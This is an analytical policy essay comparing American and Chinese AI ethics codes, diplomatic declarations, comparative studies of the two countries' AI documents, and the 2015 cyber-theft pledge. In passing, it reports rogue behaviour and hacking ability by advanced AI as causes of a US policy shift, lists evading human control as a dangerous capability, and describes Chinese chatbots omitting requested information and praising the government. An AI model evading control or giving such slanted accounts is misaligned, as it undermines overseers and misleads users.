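- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and auditors can check its methods, data and design.
- Reliable: every system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
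- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can switch off those that misbehave.

Lawyers made some changes to the Pentagon's AI principles that matter for loss of control. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reports that the advisory board debated whether to require a way for humans to shut a system down, then settled on "human or automated disengagement". The final version dropped that phrase, so it requires an off switch but doesn't specify who or what may use it. However, the department extended the duty to understand a system from "technical experts" to all relevant staff. The Pentagon's AI centre, which was to put the principles into practice, also hired an ethicist.

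The State Department followed in 2023 with its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, which states that military use of AI "can and should be ethical". *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, reproduces the main commitments. Armed forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", weigh its risks against its benefits, and minimise accidents and unintended bias. The declaration is not legally binding. It relies on each state to regulate itself and gives no state the right to check on another.

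The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) became the main statement of what the American government wanted from AI, although it isn't an ethics code. In it, the administration told its standards institute to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the voluntary risk framework, and told the institute's AI testing centre to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The diplomatic part calls for an "enduring global alliance" built on American technology that would keep adversaries from "free-riding", and one of its headings is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

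The plan contains more on safety than its reputation suggests. It states that the inner workings of the most advanced AI are poorly understood, and it directs the Pentagon's research agency to start a programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems. Instructions like this, given to named agencies, are easier to check than a principle. A Chinese official who read only the introduction, which describes a race for "global dominance", would miss these passages.

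### Surveillance beside the code

When the Pentagon announced its AI ethics code, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its AI centre, said that European allies had much in common with the United States, in "stark contrast to Russia and China", whose military uses of AI he said raised concerns about human rights, ethics and international norms. In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University who writes for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, makes a similar argument about civilian AI. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control. Basu's evidence includes the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and exports of facial recognition systems. Basu also warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever people use it.

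Some American analysts want Washington to act against censorship in Chinese AI models as well as criticize it. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a copy of the plan with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One researcher, Michael Depp, called testing Chinese models for party values "a great first step" and wanted the government to support people who retrain the models to remove the censorship.

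All this is a fair description of Chinese practice, but it doesn't prove that the ethics codes are fake, because the codes don't promise what the critics accuse China of withholding. The 2021 norms forbid people to collect personal information *illegally* (非法) and protect *lawful* (合法) rights, and the 2023 Initiative likewise opposes "illegal collection and use of personal information". Surveillance that Chinese law permits breaks neither text, which will disappoint readers who expected the word "privacy" to limit what the police can do.

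American texts have the same loophole. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. A presidential memorandum in June banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). That ban does not protect Chinese citizens. Each government in effect promises to obey its own law, and neither thinks much of the other's. The American promise is better because American courts and newspapers give outsiders better means of finding out when the government breaks the law. Better-written Chinese principles would not remove that difference, because it comes from the two countries' institutions.

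A government's surveillance of its citizens is also weak evidence about how it would handle catastrophic risk, since a government that watches people closely may be especially keen to stop one of them from building a pathogen.

### What "secure and controllable" means

A more precise American worry is that Beijing might define the terms of an agreement differently from Washington. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, raised it shortly before the September 2026 summit. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he might have meant protecting users, or protecting China's own technology and national security against foreign threats. Kimmel notes that the same ambiguity already exists in cybersecurity. He writes that an agreement on words the two governments define differently would carry little weight.

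The Chinese phrase is 安全可控, one of the eight headings in the committee's 2019 principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence"). Translation is part of the problem, because 安全 covers both "safety" and "security". An English translator has to choose, and "secure" suggests policing more than "safe" does.

The 2021 norms help settle the meaning of 可控, "controllable". They define it through the rights to refuse, leave and halt an AI system, meaning control by the people who deal with the system. National security appears 17 articles later, in a rule on misuse that strictly bans endangering it (严禁危害国家安全), so the committee kept the two ideas separate. The Beijing Principles use controllability in the same engineering sense, listing it with robustness and reliability.

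The suspicion that "safety" means regime security fits China's binding rules much better. The 2023 measures on generative AI require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The regulation therefore serves safety in the engineering sense and also extends censorship to a new technology. American negotiators have good reason to ask which of these their Chinese counterparts mean by 安全. They can get round the difficulty by writing down an action, since "a person can shut the system down" is less ambiguous than "controllable" in any language.

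### Who writes the rules

Basu charges more broadly that China wants to reshape international rules to match its domestic politics. The new organization in Shanghai would let it build agreement among friendly governments and then take a common position to the United Nations. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) shows that supporters present the same project as an open and inclusive alternative to an American approach centred on export controls.

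China wants influence over the rules, and its diplomats barely conceal it. But Basu adds that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to suit its values and companies in much the same way. The US openly intends to do so again with AI, and its Action Plan states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". If wanting to write the rules were proof of bad faith, it would discredit both countries' principles.

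It would be more damaging if China used its new organization to weaken safety rules elsewhere, but so far there is little evidence either way. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not endorsed the institutions Beijing proposed. By the end of July, 36 governments had signed up to one of them, the Shanghai organization. That is a diplomatic success, but signing doesn't mean they follow Chinese thinking on AI. Pakistan and Georgia joined and also endorsed a statement on responsible military AI that China declined to sign, presumably because they saw no conflict between the two.

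### Chip controls and closed groups

Chinese objections start with timing, because Washington asked Beijing to trust American restraint while restricting China's access to technology. Washington moved in 2019 to keep the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China, banned sales of high-end Nvidia chips in October 2022 and extended the limits on machines a year later, according to Asia Times (2026). The State Department unveiled its declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023, four months after the chip ban. The first endorsers were largely American allies and partners. Amber Wang reported for the *South China Morning Post* that 45 countries had joined by mid-November 2023, with China "notably absent". *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the count at 47 a week later.

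Xiao's March essay explains this reading historically. Chinese and American researchers once attended the same conferences, and ideas such as human-centred AI and "meaningful human control" grew out of those contacts. American policy then began to treat AI as a matter of national competition, and later of national security. Xiao writes that some countries now settle the rules within their alliances and leave out many others, including China. On this account, the shared principles are genuine, and the security policy that grew up around them drove the two countries apart.

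Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction more sharply in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, distrusting American trade policy but taking American safety documents at face value. The report criticises export controls as strategic measures "under the guise of 'technology control'" and blames zero-sum thinking for reducing the scope for cooperation. Yet it presents the voluntary US risk framework, and American work with other countries on testing advanced models, as useful contributions to AI safety. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, and its co-leaders are Yi Zeng, who drafted the Beijing Principles, and a Cambridge researcher. The group's members come from several countries, so the report isn't a pure sample of Chinese opinion, but large Chinese companies and state bodies contributed to it.

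The factual part of the charge is correct. Washington does control chip exports and organise its AI diplomacy around allies, and the Action Plan announces both policies. Some American analysts have doubts about the plan's tone. Vivek Chilukuri, another CNAS commentator, saw a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking even friendly countries to rely on American technology.

### Safety talk as a trap

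A harsher Chinese view is that Washington uses AI safety to hold other countries back. Chen Xia, a Shandong-based columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote before the September talks that Washington wanted global AI rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage. Chen expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", no compromise on technology exports, and more open containment after the American midterm elections. Kimmel mentions an op-ed in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade". A July commentary in the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, was calmer. The commentary, also translated by Asia Times, attributed American anxiety to the success of Chinese models and predicted that Washington, having given up hope of eliminating China as a competitor, would try to prolong its lead.

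Some of Chen's predictions have come true. Washington did not relax its chip restrictions for the September summit, and it tightened them on 16 November, about two weeks after the midterms. But it had been tightening them since 2022 under two presidents, so the election may not have affected the timing. The leaders still met in Shenzhen three days after the November tightening.

Until recently, a larger problem with the idea of a trap was that Washington played down safety. A government using safety as a cover for containing China would be expected to talk about it a great deal. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments at a summit in Paris, in Basu's summary, that winning the race came first and that safety concerns were a hindrance. Washington was restricting China's chips in the name of national security and American leadership, so it had little need for another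 justification.

Chinese suspicion of American safety warnings became more reasonable in 2026, when American officials began to discuss AI safety and dangerous Chinese models in the same interviews, as Treasury Secretary Bessent did after Shenzhen. If they keep doing this, Chinese readers will find it harder to tell a warning about a real hazard from an argument against a competitor. They would find a safety proposal easier to believe if it put equal burdens on American models, because Washington would be giving something up.

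Kimmel describes American hawks who are also suspicious of Beijing. They think China enters talks to look responsible and delay binding rules while giving up very little, and they cite its slow enforcement of earlier promises and its copying of American models. Each side therefore has people who believe the other's interest in safety is a way of slowing their own country down. These beliefs are unlikely to both be true of the same negotiation unless the two governments are equally cynical.

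### Which principles led to anything

In China, binding rules followed the codes in one area, commercial services. Zeng and colleagues cite the 2023 measures on generative AI and later rules on labelling AI-made content, which together require safety assessments and labels. The 2021 norms had already asked suppliers to tell users when a product contained AI and to monitor its quality. It is hard to prove that the norms caused the regulations, since regulators had reasons of their own, including censorship. Still, a foreign reader could have used the norms to predict fairly well what companies would later have to do.

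Nothing comparable is visible for the armed forces or the security services. The 2023 measures apply to companies that offer AI to the public, while the government's own conduct is covered by the article on proper use of power, which carries no penalty. Beijing carried out its diplomatic principles more fully, following the 2023 Initiative with an action plan in 2025 and an organization in 2026. The Initiative had supported talks on an international AI institution within the United Nations. China then founded its own in Shanghai, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing and the agreement invokes the UN Charter.

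Chinese officials have consistently promised to keep AI under human control, in 2021, in 2023 and in Xi's speech of July 2026. This is some reassurance about the stated policy, but such a promise is easy to make and to repeat.

The American record is more eventful. The Pentagon adopted its AI principles during Trump's first term. It kept them when Biden took office in 2021 and built on them with an implementation memorandum and then a strategy, both listed by the Department of the Air Force. Trump's second administration turned against the principles and did them the most harm, even though a Republican administration had adopted them.

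The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, undercut its five AI principles in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. It promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI. In the memorandum, Hegseth tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth also rejected "equitable", one of the five principles: "Gone are the days of equitable AI" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). "Responsible", which had meant careful and answerable staff, now meant AI that was truthful, secure and legal.

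The memorandum's list of "blockers" that the department had to remove covers data sharing, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, but not ethics. Defense One (2026) therefore went slightly too far in reporting that the strategy counted responsible AI and ethics among them. The memorandum doesn't mention or cancel the 2020 principles, though Hegseth did order officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line. Traceable, reliable and governable AI may therefore still be policy. But the department would use testing to find out whether a system is reliable, so treating testing as an obstacle weakens the reliability principle even if it stays in force.

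The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was a clearer signal. Klare writes that in February Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude model to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the dispute went to court. Penalizing its own AI companies can be a costly signal of a government's sincerity, but here the government punished a company for keeping limits that the government's own ethics code might well have supported. The official explanation, that elected governments rather than contractors should decide how to use weapons, is a serious one, but it is unlikely to have reassured anyone in Beijing.

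US policy then changed again. The June memorandum requires "rigorous security and functionality measures" for AI in national security work, including testing and verification. An executive order issued a few days earlier set up voluntary government reviews of the most powerful models before release. Klare attributes the change to rogue behaviour by advanced AI, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the fight over who controls military AI. American officials became more careful out of fear rather than ethical principle.

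Changes of president are thus only part of the problem for a Chinese reader. Trump cancelled Biden's order, as many had expected, but his administration also went from attacking constraints in January to writing new ones in June. Beijing could reasonably give American codes little weight and instead watch what worries American officials, since those worries seem to predict their actions better. That could even help cooperation on catastrophic risk, if both governments have the same fears.

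### Who signed what

The US and Chinese governments have had at least ten chances since 2019 to accept or refuse an AI text that both had reason to notice. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, documents the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Date | Text | Who led it | United States | China |
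|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD AI principles | OECD | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Netherlands | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on advanced AI | Britain | Signed | Signed |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | United States | Author | Did not endorse |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | United States | Sponsor | Co-sponsor |
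| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | China | Supported | Sponsor |
| 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | South Korea | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| 2025 | UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons | States without nuclear weapons | Opposed or abstained | Opposed or abstained |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
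| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Did not sign | Founder |

A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, gives the impression that China stayed out of both the 2023 and 2024 military AI summits. RSIS lists the documents individually and says China endorsed the first, so its version is probably right.

The two UN resolutions of 2024 are the best evidence that authorship alone doesn't decide whether Washington or Beijing will support a text. Within four months, each government backed a resolution its rival had written, even though chip controls were in force and relations were poor. Both resolutions were about development and the benefits of AI, and neither required a great power to give anything up. Military texts got less support, and so did the one that came with an institution in the rival's territory.

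A text written by a neutral country can also fail to win over both powers. Middle powers wrote the texts from The Hague, Bletchley, Seoul and A Coruña. The United States and China both accepted the first two, but China refused the Seoul text and both refused the one from A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed on the day. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 countries, still without the United States or China.

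The American refusal seems odd. According to Reuters, the A Coruña text affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourages clear chains of command and calls for testing and training. The State Department had asked other countries to accept much the same in 2023. China's refusal is almost as odd, since its own Initiative calls for responsible military AI and it had signed the first summit's statement. Nine months after A Coruña, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

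Distrust of the other side's ethics doesn't explain this well, because neither government was asked to rely on the other's code. RSIS mentions Washington's worse relations with Beijing and with Europe, where Trump's interest in Greenland had caused alarm. It also says that states with nuclear weapons don't want conditions on how they deploy them. A private understanding between two leaders constrains each of them less than endorsing a list of 20 principles in front of other governments would.

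Kimmel also attributes the failure of earlier US-China talks to causes other than disbelief in an ethics code: political crises such as Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, a crisis telephone that nobody answered and a promise that nobody could enforce. Differing definitions are, however, among Kimmel's worries about the future. Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate 12 possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The sample is small and drawn from one diplomat's contacts, but these officials had direct experience of such talks, and their pessimism was about whether talks could produce anything.

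## What 44 American and Chinese AI documents say when compared

Critics who dismiss the other country's AI principles may be partly misreading them. A team from Cambridge and Beijing that included Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing Principles, made this case in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that mistrust between cultures comes more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. It also argues that countries can agree on practical rules without first agreeing on values.

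Five years later, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) compared the two countries' own AI documents in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. They found a good deal of overlap, though more in the countries' concerns than in how they address them.

### The case for misunderstanding

One misunderstanding discussed in the 2020 paper concerns China's social credit system, which Western media often describe as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Scholars who had studied it found many separate platforms, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores, and many measures aimed at fraud and local corruption. Another is that Westerners tend to assume Chinese companies can do what they like with personal data, but in 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to protect it. Chinese observers make mistakes too, such as treating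 the United States as the whole West and overlooking how much European privacy law differs from American law.

Language makes this worse, mostly for Western readers, because Chinese researchers usually read English but few Western researchers read Chinese. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* describes a dispute that may have arisen from the word "the". An English translation of China's 2017 AI plan gave the 2030 goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, told an audience that China meant to dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, objected that China wanted to be *a* global centre, not *the* centre. Chinese has no articles, so the original wording doesn't settle the question, and Fu had an obvious reason to prefer the milder reading.

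These examples show that misunderstandings exist, but not how much of the distrust they cause. Someone who learns that China has no national citizen score may still object to its blacklists. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain over the relationship between individual, society and state, and over how closely to link civilian and military work.

Their second argument draws on law and philosophy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people can agree on how to decide a particular case while disagreeing about the underlying theory. He called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". In John Rawls's similar idea of an "overlapping consensus", several groups support the same norm, each for its own reasons. The philosopher Charles Taylor applied this idea to human rights, which Western philosophers and Buddhists can both support even though they see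 the individual's place in the world very differently.

Another philosopher, Pak-Hang Wong, objected that norms reached this way risk being too "thin" to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is stronger when several traditions independently justify it. That seems right for a norm specific enough to forbid something. A duty to test whether new models can help people make pathogens could have Confucian, liberal and purely selfish supporters and still require something specific. The norm "AI should be safe" has just as many supporters mainly because it requires so little.

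### Forty-four documents and 430 passages

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each dealt with. They graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

The overlap was strong on transparency and reliability, moderate on dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. The overlap on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a weapon or evading human control, matters most for catastrophic risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains the gap in this area: American AI companies defined these capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese companies acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it.

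The weak grade on privacy seems to conflict with the 2020 paper, which used privacy as a leading example of an exaggerated difference. The two claims could both be true, since China can protect personal data from companies more than Westerners realise while American and Chinese authors still write about privacy differently. Either way, the two governments don't need to agree about privacy to prevent an engineered pandemic.

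A more serious difficulty is that Siddiqui and colleagues found less overlap on methods of governance than on risks. Proponents of "incompletely theorized agreement" hope that people who differ in principle will converge in practice. These documents came closer to the reverse, with similar concerns but different practices. The two governments could still agree on a joint rule that demands the same result from their companies, and each could enforce it in its own way. But negotiators would have to write that rule rather than copy it from what both countries already do.

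Siddiqui and colleagues considered more than overlap when recommending topics. They wanted governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors, because these are matters of national security. Technical bodies could take on reliability and testing standards, and companies could work on content provenance, which means tracing where text or images came from. Because they set aside topics that were too sensitive or tied to existing tensions, their list shows where talks might start but gives little evidence of how far talks could go.

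### Why they left out international declarations

Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations from the comparison. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, so including it would have produced perfect overlap and proved almost nothing. An American sceptic could call any agreeable sentence in China's Global AI Governance Initiative propaganda, because China wrote the document for foreign governments.

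That reply is harder to make about a rule for Chinese companies. If regulators filled it with worries they didn't have, their own companies would waste money on the wrong precautions. In cheap-talk terms, the regulators and the companies they are addressing have much closer interests than Beijing and Washington do, and foreign readers are not the intended audience.

Domestic documents are better evidence of what a government worries about than anything it says at a summit, but they can mislead too. A company may publish a safety policy to please its regulator or prevent a stricter law, and officials in both capitals know that foreigners translate what they write.

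### How far to trust the grades

The researchers collected their documents in April 2024, and their American sample relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order. Trump revoked that order in the month their paper came out, so part of the overlap they found was with a policy no longer in effect. The sample also had only 14 American documents, so one long order can shift the result a good deal.

They reported no formal check of agreement between coders either. In such a check, two people code the same passages separately, and a statistic such as Cohen's kappa compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by luck:

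κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because two coders who each marked 80% of passages at random as being about safety would agree 68% of the time by chance. Without a check like this, a reader can't tell how many of the 430 passages another team would have sorted differently. Another team would probably find the same difference between "strong" and "weak", but might not reproduce a "moderate" rating.

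Later evidence suggests that the pattern has lasted even though the documents have changed. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (August 2026) describes shared concern about cyberattacks, misuse by non-state actors and the spread of powerful models. The two countries' methods still differ, with China requiring companies to file their algorithms and assess their safety while Washington relies on voluntary cooperation. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), the United States still had no binding federal AI law in early 2026.

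The closest American counterpart to China's mandatory rules is now state law, which a comparison limited to federal documents would miss. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes models helping with biological and nuclear weapons.

The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities may now be too low. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that a 2025 Chinese safety framework lists the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. However, the drafters of another Chinese standard had dropped their wording on biological weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, has also begun testing its models in ways that resemble American and British practice.

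### The same word for different things

Counting shared topics can't show whether the two countries mean the same thing by them. Transparency, one of the topics with strong overlap, could mean explaining a decision to the person it affects or filing an algorithm with China's Cyberspace Administration.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that this problem runs through the whole subject. They took official American, Chinese and European texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appeared within 15 words of "safety" or its Chinese equivalent, 安全 (*anquan*). For two words x and y, their score compares how often the words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

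NPMI = log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −log p(x,y)

A score of 0 means that two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together. In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was closest to "stability" (0.24), followed by "testing" and "rights" (both 0.23). Guo and Zhang conclude that the US government treats AI as an engineered system that has to work well, while the Chinese government treats it as social infrastructure that has to stay stable. They argue that coordination fails because the two governments are regulating different things, and that goodwill would not fix this.

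The American half of this evidence is very thin. The counts published with the scores show "robustness" in 15 windows of text and "reliability" in another 15. A 15-word window that moves forward one word at a time catches a single use of a word 15 times, so each of these words probably appeared only once in the processed American texts. The Chinese result rests on slightly more evidence, since 135 windows would mean about nine uses of "stability". But "testing" scored almost as high, and an American engineer would also associate it with safety.

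Guo and Zhang's conclusion is also too strong. Biden and Xi still agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, presumably because both understood what such a decision is. Guo and Zhang do acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal and may not match enforcement.

Alex Colville has better evidence of a real difference, because it comes from rules that Chinese companies have to follow. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that took effect in November 2025. They require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. They also list 31 safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Sample questions sold as a supplement treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes,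 two named none and only described the government's good work.

Western researchers had taken a December 2024 safety pledge by 17 Chinese companies as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. Colville calls that agreement an "imagined convergence" because ten of those companies contributed to the new standards. This is also a misunderstanding, but it makes the two countries look closer than they are. An American negotiator who hears that a Chinese model has passed its safety tests might assume the tests checked whether it would help with pathogens, when many of the questions were about politics.

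The Chinese standards still cover some of what Americans worry about. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones and that scientists are right to discuss catastrophe. American and Chinese experts have also written joint glossaries to define their terms.

### Are the values really different?

Some Chinese scholars think the differences involve more than vocabulary. Cai and Yin (2025), in *Cultural and Ethical Foundations of AI Governance Divergence*, trace them to Confucian and liberal ethics. In their account, collective welfare comes first in China's model, and the government leads and is judged by results. Western models start from individual rights and treat governance more like a contract among many parties. If they are right, better translation would clarify the disagreement but not reduce it.

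Local policies don't fit well with the prediction that culture shapes AI policy at every level of government. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* (2026) summarises a study of 200 policy documents from 2016 to July 2024. Local strategies converged while national ones diverged, and a region's wealth and technical capacity mattered more than its political system. Guangdong's policies resembled California's, and Qinghai's resembled Montana's. But these policies mostly covered skills, investment and public services, on which Confucians and liberals have little reason to disagree.

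Public surveys don't clearly show whether Americans and Chinese people agree on AI ethics. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems with different ethical features. Overall, participants most valued privacy, fairness and transparency, but preferences varied by country, and responsibility was the only specific feature that mattered to the largest group, 47% of participants. Even people who share a preference for privacy might mean different things by it. In interviews for *Lost in Translation* (2026), some people described privacy as something they negotiate within relationships, rather than as personal control over data.

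The differences over privacy, speech and the power of the state are probably real, and clearing up mistakes about social credit will not remove them. It is much less clear that they prevent cooperation on catastrophic risk, and Cai doesn't think they do. Cai's *Shared safety responsibility* (2026) calls for the two countries to report incidents, compare testing methods and develop shared terms for risks. Cai's *Triadic Contest* (2026) describes a collision between American, Chinese and European models of governance and still proposes minimal guardrails.

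Sheehan (2026), an American specialist, reaches a similar position. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* says each country's rules are "often wildly misunderstood from afar", but Sheehan doesn't expect explanation to produce trust. Sheehan wants each side to make its own AI safer for its own reasons and to use talks to learn what the other understands. An official who can explain in detail how the tests work gives some evidence of real effort, because that knowledge is hard to fake, whereas claiming to take a risk "very seriously" proves nothing. Even then, the government could decide not to act on what it knows.

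The limits Cai sets on cooperation have little to do with Confucian ethics. Cai writes that China could not accept one country's test results as an international standard, or let safety evaluation become a pretext for intrusive audits of training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). American companies would probably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors.

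## The 2015 cyber-theft pledge and the unanswered military telephone

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, he and Barack Obama made a pledge on cyber-theft and extended the arrangements for emergency contact between their armed forces. Neither measure concerned AI, but both were narrow and practical, as Sheehan and others now want AI agreements to be. Within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and in 2023 the Chinese military left an American call unanswered.

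### What the two presidents promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the US and Chinese governments each pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Because of the word "knowingly", a government can excuse itself by saying it was unaware of what hackers on its territory were doing. Because of the clause on intent, the pledge does not cover ordinary spying. A state could steal the design of a fighter aircraft for its air force without breaking the pledge, but stealing the same files to help its aircraft makers sell more planes would break it.

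The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to hold a high-level dialogue twice a year and to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. They appointed no inspectors and named no penalties. The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Obama asking "are words followed by actions?" and warning that he could still impose sanctions on hackers. He also accepted that Xi couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

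The pledge looked empty. Xi had said days earlier that his government did not steal commercial secrets "in any form", so he was promising not to do something he denied doing. CrowdStrike still counted it as a win in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, because China had for the first time recognised a difference between spying for the state and spying for companies.

That distinction suited Washington better than Beijing. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Chinese officials had called it hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden exposed widespread American espionage. China's concept of national security also explicitly includes economic security, according to The Strategist, the blog of an Australian think tank. Under that concept, an official could regard helping a state oil company as security work. In 2012 one such company asked Chinese military intelligence for information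 on American oil and gas firms to strengthen its position in negotiations.

### Two years of pressure

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, another American security company, describes the events before the pledge. In February 2013 the company publicly attributed years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Obama raised the subject with Xi that June, though Snowden's leaks weakened his position. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged another government's personnel over commercial hacking. An order in April 2015 allowed sanctions on hackers, and by late summer newspapers reported that the administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

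On 16 September, nine days before the pledge, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Segal and Laskai write that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, later said that the pledge had taken two years of pressure and that the United States "didn't give up anything" in return (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

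### How the pledge spread

China made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. The text, which Lawfare reproduced, closely follows the Obama-Xi wording, including the clause on intent, but is slightly stricter because it omits "knowingly". The Asia-Pacific economies in APEC adopted a version of the pledge a year later.

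The pledge was an impressive diplomatic result, and it gave other governments a text to cite when they had complaints. But it looks closer to mimicry than to norm localization. Chinese diplomats accepted a foreign distinction almost word for word just before a summit, and nobody tied the rule to an older Chinese idea or removed the part that clashed with economic security.

### The fall in Chinese hacking

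Fortune (2015) counted 11 new hacking attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline of the first three weeks, the earliest one day after the pledge. PBS's *Chinese cyberattacks on U.S. companies continue, despite cyberagreement* (2015) reported seven, against technology and pharmaceutical companies. CrowdStrike blocked the attempts, so nobody learned what the hackers would have taken or who would have received it.

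In records going back to early 2013, FireEye identified 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and 182 of these intrusions hit American networks. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and the number dropped further just before Xi's visit. Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

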